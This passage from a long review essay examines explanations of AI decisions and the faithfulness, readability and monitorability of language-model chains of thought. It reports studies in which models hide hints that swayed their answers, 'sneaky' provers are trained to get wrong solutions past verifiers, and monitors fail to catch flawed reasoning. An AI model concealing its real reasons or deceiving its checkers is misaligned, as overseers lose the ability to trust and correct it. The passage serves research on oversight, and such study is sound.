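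One of the 60 earns $45,000. The explanation implies that the lender should have approved her, so it gives her no reason for the refusal and nothing useful to contest. The 60 make up 30% of the refused applicants, so fidelity is only 70% among the people with the most reason to ask for an explanation. If the black box had instead refused only 100 of the 1,000, the rule "approve everyone" would have 90% fidelity overall and be wrong about every refusal.

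Rudin concludes that nobody can trust such explanations because nobody knows which ones are wrong. That goes a little too far, since the lender can run both the rule and the black box on each application and see where they disagree. Doing so would identify the 60 people with wrong explanations, but it wouldn't give them the reason for their decisions.

Checking for agreement also misses what Rudin considers the more important problem, that two models can give the same output for different reasons. A model of re-arrest might use only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data she has studied. A second model could imitate it well by using race, but would wrongly suggest to a defendant that the first model's prediction was based on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did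 too. Higher fidelity would not solve this problem, because fidelity measures only whether the outputs agree.

### Explanations for a stated purpose

An incomplete explanation can still answer a specific question. Suppose a regulator asks whether the lender's model uses postcodes. If it doesn't, revealing an applicant's postcode never changes the average in the calculation above, so the postcode's exact SHAP value is zero for everyone. A nonzero value for even one applicant would therefore show that the model uses postcodes, even if the SHAP values describe the rest of the model badly.

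Rudin accepts uses like this. She calls such outputs useful "summary statistics" of a model's predictions and objects mainly to the word "explanation". Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, are harsher and call explainable AI "fool's gold". Like Rudin, they prefer interpretable models, but they accept that in medicine and elsewhere this may mean using a less accurate model.

The defence works only if people know which questions an explanation can answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but when they needed information the explanations did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, a curve showed how one applicant's score would change with one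 feature, and participants treated the look of the curve as evidence of how important that feature was.

Further explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first says what an explanation cannot show and then offers one that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

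### Testing people who work in education and property

Some researchers define interpretability by what users can do with a model or what they report about it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both what users could do and what they reported on two policy problems. In the first, a model used 1,044 records of Portuguese students to predict who would fail, so that schools could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of students. In the second, a model used 21,613 records of houses in King County, Washington, to predict which would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of the houses.

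For the first problem, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education, and for the second, 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one interpretable model (either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula) and one black box (a random forest with or without SHAP values). Every display included each feature's overall importance.

For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named its most important feature overall. They then used five-point scales to rate how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

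Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes. Bell and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the four measures differed, but their statistics show that participants in both surveys rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing. The difference in felt understanding was also significant in the housing survey, and it appears to favour the black boxes.

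People had particular trouble with tree diagrams. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose one feature as the most important, 24 chose another and 20 chose a third. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the house's grade. Bell and colleagues think people who saw a tree tended to pick a feature from its first question or from the bottom of the diagram, even though they had information about which features mattered most.

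These results are weaker evidence that people understood the black boxes than they may seem. Participants could complete the second task by reading each feature's importance off the display. Some also misunderstood the task, because they saw one student or house but had to answer about the whole model.

The first task required only one yes-or-no prediction per model, and participants may have gotten it right through common sense, since anyone might expect a student with poor grades to fail. In the education survey, even people who said they were confused predicted well if they had seen the black box without SHAP. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that less information can help, but these participants may have relied on their own judgment of the student.

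The most accurate black box, a boosted-tree method called XGBoost, classified 89% of cases correctly in both problems, and the best interpretable model 88%. The only large gap was in the housing models' precision among the top quarter of cases, 85% for XGBoost and 78% for the best interpretable model. But no participant saw XGBoost. The random forest they saw had a precision of 78%, the same as the decision tree's.

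### Asking medical students for ratings

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, relied on ratings alone. They trained five kinds of model both to detect heart disease from 13 features of 303 patients and to detect tumours in 3,762 brain scans. They then showed medical students how each model presented individual predictions, without telling them how accurate the models were. The students rated how good each explanation was on a seven-point scale. After exclusions, 100 students remained for the heart task and 101 for the scans.

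| Model | Heart: accuracy (%) | Heart: median rating | Scans: accuracy (%) | Scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.43 | 4 | 44.47 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.86 | 6 | 57.98 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.34 | 3.5 | 65.66 | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.52 | 5 | 66.04 | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.42 | 2 | 89.45 | 2 |

A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on each side. The neural network came without any explanation.

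DARPA's chart showed explainability falling steadily as performance rose. Herm and colleagues instead found three groups: students rated the tree-based models high, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the network low. Linear regression was the least accurate model on both tasks, yet the students rated it below the trees. The researchers concluded that the usual trade-off curve is a misleading oversimplification. In an earlier study, the same group (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with four data sets.

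Students rated the random forest about as highly as the single tree, although Breiman had given forests an F. As Herm and colleagues acknowledge, the students did not see all 100 trees in the forest. They were judging a display that left out most of the model.

The ratings are also a poor guide to how good a model is. Always answering "no tumour" would be right for 55% of the scans. The decision tree is barely more accurate than that and linear regression is much less accurate, yet students gave the two models' explanations median ratings of 4 and 3, respectively.

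In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues asked 98 people to rate explanations of the neural network for brain scans. The network's accuracy was 89.45% throughout. Without an explanation, its median rating was 2. Highlighting the parts of a scan that were relevant to the prediction raised this to 6, as did showing similar scans with their predictions. Explaining which areas generally influenced the network's predictions raised it only to 3.

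The rating went up by four points without any loss of accuracy, which is a numerical version of the argument that interpretability is free. But the researchers deliberately set aside whether the explanations described the network correctly. They suspect that people liked seeing the tumour pointed out. A highlighted tumour would look equally convincing if the network had based its answer on something else.

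### Felt and tested understanding

Herm and colleagues measured only felt understanding, which is how well people think they understand a model. They assumed, without checking, that it correlates with tested understanding, which is how well people answer questions about the model that have right answers.

People's ratings of their understanding can rise for reasons unrelated to what they learn. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to plots of a model's behaviour raised 128 participants' ratings of their understanding and trust. Fluent text might raise these ratings even if it were inaccurate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Participants who received explanations were more likely to accept an AI system's decisions,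 even incorrect ones.

People's preferences can also differ from their test results. In a study of 43 people, *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compared ways of highlighting the parts of a photograph that matter to a classifier. Participants chose the paper's own method as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM, an older method, in 15.2%. When they named the object from the highlighted parts alone, they were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. This test measured whether people could recognise the object, not whether they could predict the classifier's output.

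*Conversational Explanations* (2025) uses a test that depends more directly on the explanations. Participants see three image classifiers that make the same decisions on five images and have to work out from the explanations alone which classifier is most accurate on other images.

The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds a trade-off. Suppose a hospital choosing among the models for brain scans requires a median rating of 6. The neural network with highlighted scans qualifies, so the requirement does not reduce accuracy.

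Suppose the hospital requires simulatability instead. The network fails because nobody could work through it by hand. The decision tree qualifies because a person can use it to classify a scan by answering at most six questions, but it is 31 percentage points less accurate than the network. The hospital might reduce that loss by having doctors measure meaningful features of each scan and training a tree on those. If it relied on the ratings, it would have no reason to try.

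## Checkable, readable and faithful reasoning in language models

A language model needs no extra software to write something that looks like an explanation. Many models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an early calculation can change the answer.

Developers want to use this text for oversight by having a monitor, either a person or another model, read it and raise an alarm if it contains, for example, a plan to trick a user into handing over control of a computer. Researchers often say that this requires "legible" reasoning. The word may mean that a reader can check the answer, follow the text, or learn from it what produced the answer. A text can have one of these properties without the others.

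### Checkability

Reasoning is checkable if a weaker judge can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, even when the incorrect ones are written to convince. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, use "legibility" in this sense. In their set-up, a large model (the prover) solves grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model (the verifier) scores each solution from 0 to 1.

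Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, π(x)) the verifier's score for it. Let c(x, π(x)) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect checkability then has two conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same family as π, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that no prover in that family, even one trained to deceive, can get a wrong solution accepted. Together, these conditions rule out verifiers that accept everything or reject everything.

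Real models never meet these conditions exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues measure how close they come. The measures are how often the prover is right, how many of its correct solutions the verifier accepts, and how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions from a "sneaky" prover. The last figure depends on how much effort goes into making the wrong solutions convincing, and the researchers could test only a limited amount.

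Kirchner and colleagues' definition of legibility concerns only whether the answer is right. A solution with a faulty step counts as correct if its final answer is correct, and they state that their definition leaves out how the prover reasoned. Legibility also depends on the judge, since a mathematician can catch errors that a schoolchild would miss. They measured legibility to people by how accurately human judges marked solutions under time pressure, and found that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for these judges to evaluate.

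### Readability and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "legibility", but for readability, meaning whether a person can follow the text. A confused argument can get full marks under this definition if a reader can see what it claims, whereas Kirchner and colleagues count a fluent wrong solution that fools the judge as a failure of legibility.

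Emmons and colleagues have a language model rate each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible, or not in the user's language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A separate coverage score, also from 0 to 4, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's final answer. The rater's instructions include examples in which the model correctly answers that a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5.

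| Chain of thought | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the statement that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Full derivation in English, then a mistaken "correction" to 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example shows that coverage does not guarantee faithfulness. The text ends by rejecting 5, but the model answers 5, so something other than the stated conclusion determined the answer. The text still gets full marks for coverage because a monitor could find the necessary reasoning in it.

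The researchers scored only correct answers to hard problems, where they expected a model to need written reasoning. All five models averaged above 97% of the maximum for readability and above 95% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, scored 99.2% for readability and 98.1% for coverage.

Another language model assigned those scores, and people can rate reasoning less favourably. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found R1's chains of thought harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries, after-the-fact explanations or reasoning generated by an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because Emmons and colleagues deliberately do not penalise long texts or false starts. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does penalise length, repetition and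 backtracking in its measure of "legibility", and also tests whether a weaker model can continue from a partial chain. A clear but rambling text could therefore score well under Emmons and colleagues' criteria and poorly under the 2026 paper's.

### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A judge who sees a re-arrest prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be in the worst position, because the judge will mistake the stated reasons for the real ones.

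Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would already need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. By the same argument, participants in the 2025 study of R1's reasoning were rating its plausibility when they also rated it as less faithful than the alternatives.

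Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, expect any simplified explanation to be wrong in some cases. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

### Four cases that separate the properties

| Reasoning | Checkable | Readable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear proof composed after the model had reached its answer | yes | yes | no |
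| Fluent rationale that omits the hint that decided the answer | not necessarily | yes | no |
| Machine-verified formal proof that few people can follow | yes | no | unknown |
| Garbled text that the model depends on | no | no | possibly |

Suppose a model recalls the answer to a famous problem and then writes out a correct proof. Readers can check every line, but the model didn't use the proof to get the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found signs that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, can similarly reach an answer before writing out the reasoning for it. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to identify the final answer while the model was still writing. The probes could identify it far earlier than a monitor reading the text, especially on easy exam questions that mostly required recall.

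Stopping the models once a probe's confidence was high shortened their output by up to 80% on easy questions and up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions therefore came after the answer was settled. But backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probes' readings also shifted sharply, so parts of the text tracked a real change. The experiment measured only timing, so it does not show whether the text written after the answer was settled would have passed as a proof.

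A formal proof can be checkable without being readable. A model might write a proof of 50,000 lines in a formal language, and a small program could check whether each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The program could never have found the proof, but if it is free of bugs, it will reject any invalid step. Hardly anyone could follow the argument, but people would only have to read the statement at the end to confirm that the theorem proved is the one they asked for. The check also doesn't show how the model found the proof.

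### Rationales that leave out a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness without seeing inside a model by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

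Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. One claimed that a Stanford professor favoured it, for example, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times, and then calculated

faithfulness rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / all influenced responses.

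The overall rate was 69.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged information from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

Newer models did better in the two families where Young tested an older and a newer one. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% for R1 to 89.9%, and Qwen's rose from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the test included no proprietary models, so it cannot show whether the successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet have improved. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) made a broader comparison and found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

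R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies is not evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. The judging method affected the results even within Young's own data. A second method, which first searched for phrases that signal acknowledgement and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Sonnet. A text could pass the phrase search by mentioning the professor's opinion, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it.

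Someone who reads only the final answer would get a much less faithful account than someone who reads the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of responses influenced by the hint mentioned it in the chain of thought, but only 28.6% did so in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Steps that look important

Even a text that mentions everything relevant may not show a reader which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought changed the outcome. They cut the chain off before and after a step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The step's "advantage" is

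A = Q − V,

where V is the share of completions that reached the answer without the step and Q the share with it.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. The first had no effect on the outcome, but the second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

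Du and colleagues then trained language models to pick out consequential steps, meaning steps that probably changed the outcome by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of all steps were consequential. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with a wrong final answer, but only 8% to 16% were in responses with a right one. Noise in the measurements limited the achievable scores to roughly 61% and 72%, respectively. The judges may have done well on wrong responses partly because models often produced the wrong answer abruptly at the end, which is easy to spot.

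They also added a misleading cue to 100 moral dilemmas. Without the cue, 58% of the chains contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. The cue usually made the answer nearly certain before the reasoning began, so a reader would rarely have found a decisive argument in the text.

A model may still use a step that has no advantage. If it would always work out the same subtotal, writing that subtotal down does not change the expected outcome, even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results show that readable text is a poor guide to which steps were decisive, but do not establish whether the model used the other steps.

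### Garbled reasoning

Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why this allows unreadable reasoning. The probability that a model π gives answer y to question x is a sum over every possible chain of thought z:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

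When the reward depends only on the final answer, a garbled chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a clear one. When a model learns to imitate written examples, it is penalized for departing from their language. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation limits how far a model's language can drift from human language, while rewarding answers alone sets no limit. Their proof shows that this drift is possible but doesn't establish that it will happen.

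Sullivan and Koller tested when drift occurs by training three small models on school maths problems, using both reinforcement learning and imitation. Other small language models then read part of each chain of reasoning, without the question, and guessed what answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly solve the problems before training, answers were harder to guess from the reinforcement learning chains than from the imitation chains. For Qwen, which could already solve about 61%, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning to do something new. They call this guessing score "legibility" too, although it measures whether small language models can anticipate an answer rather than whether people can follow the text.

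Drift can make a model's reasoning misleading without turning it into gibberish. One of the trained models, for example, wrote about the cost of a dog when it meant the cost of grooming the dog.

Larger models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning, found by the evaluation organisation METR, that consists of stray quotation marks and fragments such as "Ear illusions." They also report that Jose (2025) removed unreadable passages from the reasoning of several leading models and found that performance fell considerably. This suggests that the models were using the passages, so such text might be faithful, although removing text may also hurt a model simply by leaving it with an unusual input. Nobody can compare reasoning with the computation behind it without knowing what the reasoning means.

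Sullivan and Koller say language drift is increasing in leading models. The examples show that unreadable reasoning occurs but not how often, so they do not contradict the high average readability that Emmons and colleagues measured in 2025.

Faithfulness and readability can also improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model only for faithfulness raised its readability, scored by Emmons and colleagues' method, by an average of 1.5 points, while training only for correct answers lowered it by 2.1.

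### Monitorability and faithfulness need separate evidence

Reasoning is monitorable if a monitor that reads it can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa, and supports this with two case studies.

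In the first case study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek looked for security flaws in code. Probes could detect from its activations whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. Classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes might have been detecting only what the model had read. Li and colleagues therefore removed the component of the activations that the vulnerability probe used. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed randomly chosen components.

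They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program copy too much text into memory. The claim was wrong because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the text.

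This is weaker than a case of faithful reasoning that nobody can monitor. The intervention had a modest effect, and Li and colleagues say it does not fully establish faithfulness. In addition, the jury was asked to separate correct analyses from incorrect ones, which is closer to checkability than to catching misbehaviour. The study does show that a monitor can fail for reasons other than unfaithful text. Two human experts with the same information agreed moderately well, so at least some of the failure was due to the jury.

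The second case study used 398 exam questions and a hint that an expert favoured a wrong option. The model switched to that option 112 times when given the hint, including 48 times when it had answered correctly without it. A monitor that was given the correct answer correctly classified all 22 selected cases as changed or unchanged by the hint.

To find where the hint acted, Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. They measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer this restored:

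R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted).

Here m is the model's margin for the correct option over the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, then R is 3/6, or half. Seven tests of this kind failed to find a small part of the network responsible for the effect. About 73% of the chains mentioned the expert, but without a known mechanism the researchers could not check whether the text described the expert's influence correctly.

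Li and colleagues point out that the monitor's perfect score is weak evidence about the chain of thought. Every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every unchanged case in the correct one, so a rule that ignored the reasoning would also have classified all 22 correctly. Good monitoring results are evidence about the reasoning only if they are better than those of a monitor that sees only the answer.

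Li and colleagues want researchers to attach a "licensing statement" to any claim about oversight. In it, researchers would name the property claimed and the text examined, and mark each link from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed.

### Whether faithfulness matters in itself

Emmons and colleagues look for signs of monitorability rather than faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Li and colleagues credit an earlier paper led by Emmons with the stronger claim that monitorability is the key property for watching a model in use.

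The argument is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. If a harmful plan is that hard, its steps have to appear in the text. A monitor then only needs to catch those steps, even if the text leaves out other things. A model whose written reasoning omits why it picked option C in a quiz might still have to write out a plan to break into a server. On this view, faithfulness matters only as far as it keeps such information in the text.

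This is a good reason not to dismiss monitoring on the basis of the hint studies. It is less reassuring about harmful actions that need little reasoning, such as changing an answer to please a user. Emmons and colleagues also say their scores describe a model's default behaviour and that developers need separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

Some uses require the chain of thought to be faithful. Li and colleagues describe a university that audits a tutoring assistant and wants to detect answers swayed by false appeals to authority and keep records of how the assistant reached its answers. Based on their second case study, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. However, it could not show students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached an answer, even with a better monitor.

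## What checkable, readable and faithful reasoning costs

Developers can't assume that a model's reasoning will be checkable, readable or faithful, so researchers have tried training for these properties. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write checkable solutions, it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss they call the legibility tax. Other researchers have since measured the cost of faithful or monitorable reasoning, but they don't all define that cost the same way.

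### A game between a prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues took both the prover, which solved grade-school maths problems, and the verifier from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. A prompt gave the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In the sneaky role, it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Training went in rounds:

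1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised on a separate set of problems by reinforcement learning. Its reward depended on its role, its answer and the verifier's score.
3. The round ended when the wrong solutions from the sneaky role scored as high as the correct ones from the helpful role. Both models then went back to their original weights, but the next verifier had the new sneaky solutions to learn from.

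The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and the researchers compared each solution's score with the batch average. The table shows the rewards for four hypothetical solutions.

| Final answer | Score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

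In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing gets the same penalty as an unconvincing wrong one. The researchers chose this rule to put convincingness ahead of correctness. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the reward they chose.

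In theory, the game need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the verifier accepted a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could exploit the mistake and lower the verifier's payoff. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could raise its own payoff by switching to a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts all its solutions and rejects every wrong one. But the proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution to any problem. A real model has limited abilities, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

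### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to give correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. The judges were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the correctness-only training, especially for problems the model could not solve reliably. After the prover-verifier game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before any of this training.

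The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies in charts. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts them at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. On those figures, the legibility tax is 20 percentage points, and the checkable model makes twice as many errors.

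Giving up those 20 points achieved less than the full definition of checkability requires. The wrong solutions in the main human test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, but the judge of a checkable model must also catch wrong solutions written to convince. The only human evidence on such solutions comes from a pilot study with ten judges, who became worse at marking sneaky solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed, because the judges saw the rounds in order over a month and might have learned or tired.

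The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one speculated about whether relatives had pressured a lemonade seller. A later one worked out how much two flatmates should pay for paint and made only one mistake. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three.

The result also depends on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to check. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were also hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

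Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that their experiment overstates the tax. The prover used one text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, and a text that is good for finding the answer may be bad for convincing the verifier. The helpful and sneaky provers were also the same network with different prompts, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof.

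### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a solver for grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. They then trained a "translator", which started from the same Llama model, to rewrite the solver's work for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. As in the original game, they also trained a sneaky version of the translator to get wrong answers accepted.

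| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3 |

Rewriting lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, or about one problem. In their version of the original game, accuracy was 34.7 points below the solver's.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of checkability. Their version of completeness no longer requires the prover to solve every problem, only that the verifier accept a solution if its answer is correct:

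c(x, π(x)) = 1 ⟹ v(x, π(x)) = 1.

They argue that accuracy does not belong in the definition, because a model may fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. This is reasonable, but it means that a prover that is always wrong counts as perfectly checkable if it is paired with a verifier that rejects everything. Accuracy becomes a separate requirement, which only the solver has to meet.

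Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. On test problems, 99.8% of translations met this definition, which is not surprising, since the translator's instructions include the solver's answer and a requirement to end with it. A match doesn't show how the solver found the answer, so a translation could give a completely different argument and still be faithful in this sense.

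It would also be faithful when the solver was wrong, as the solver was on 43% of the test problems. In such cases, the theoretical version of the game gives the faithful translator the same objective as the sneaky one, which is to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

The 56.9% therefore shows that a second model can rewrite solutions without changing many answers. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have kept the full 57.0%, so the result means little without evidence that the rewriting made solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round, a sign that the verifier had improved. They did not test whether the rewriting helped people judge the solutions.

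Kim and Lee do show some of the text. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lends in total. Before training, the translator wrote 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it still worked out the 126 but left out the addition before writing "Answer: 168". The trained sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps and ended with 126. Kim and Lee praise the trained translation for being short, but a reader now has to supply the addition, which is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A single example can't show how often this happens.

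The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of the original game's tax. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training methods from Kirchner and colleagues, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They stopped this version after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their own system also had an advantage, since it could work through a problem in one text before presenting the solution in another. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of such a scratchpad might be another main cause of the tax. Giving the original prover a scratchpad would show how much of the 34.7 points comes from not having one.

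The two-model system requires training a translator and generating a second text for every problem. Kim and Lee did not measure this extra computation. But the system could help with monitoring. Kirchner and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks could teach it to hide its intentions. With a translator, users could read the polished proof while a monitor read the original reasoning.

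### Training a model so that others can continue its reasoning

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* measured how training a model to reason faithfully affects its performance. Its method, REMUL, cuts off the model's chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other models, called listeners, continue from each point and give an answer. The original model earns a reward for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not that answer is correct.

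The paper calls reasoning faithful if a listener can use it to reach the model's conclusion. That is not the same as reflecting what produced the answer, since a listener could also follow an argument that the model composed after it had settled on a conclusion. The researchers therefore tested the trained models in three other ways:

- Hints: they added a user's opinion to the question, such as "I think the answer is Option A". When this changed the model's answer, they searched its explanation for words that credited the hint.
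- Early answers: they cut off the reasoning at intervals of 20% and made the model answer at once. If it was already right near the start, it probably did not need the rest.
- Inserted mistakes: they added an error to the reasoning and let the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, it may not have been relying on the text, though it may also have noticed the error and corrected it.

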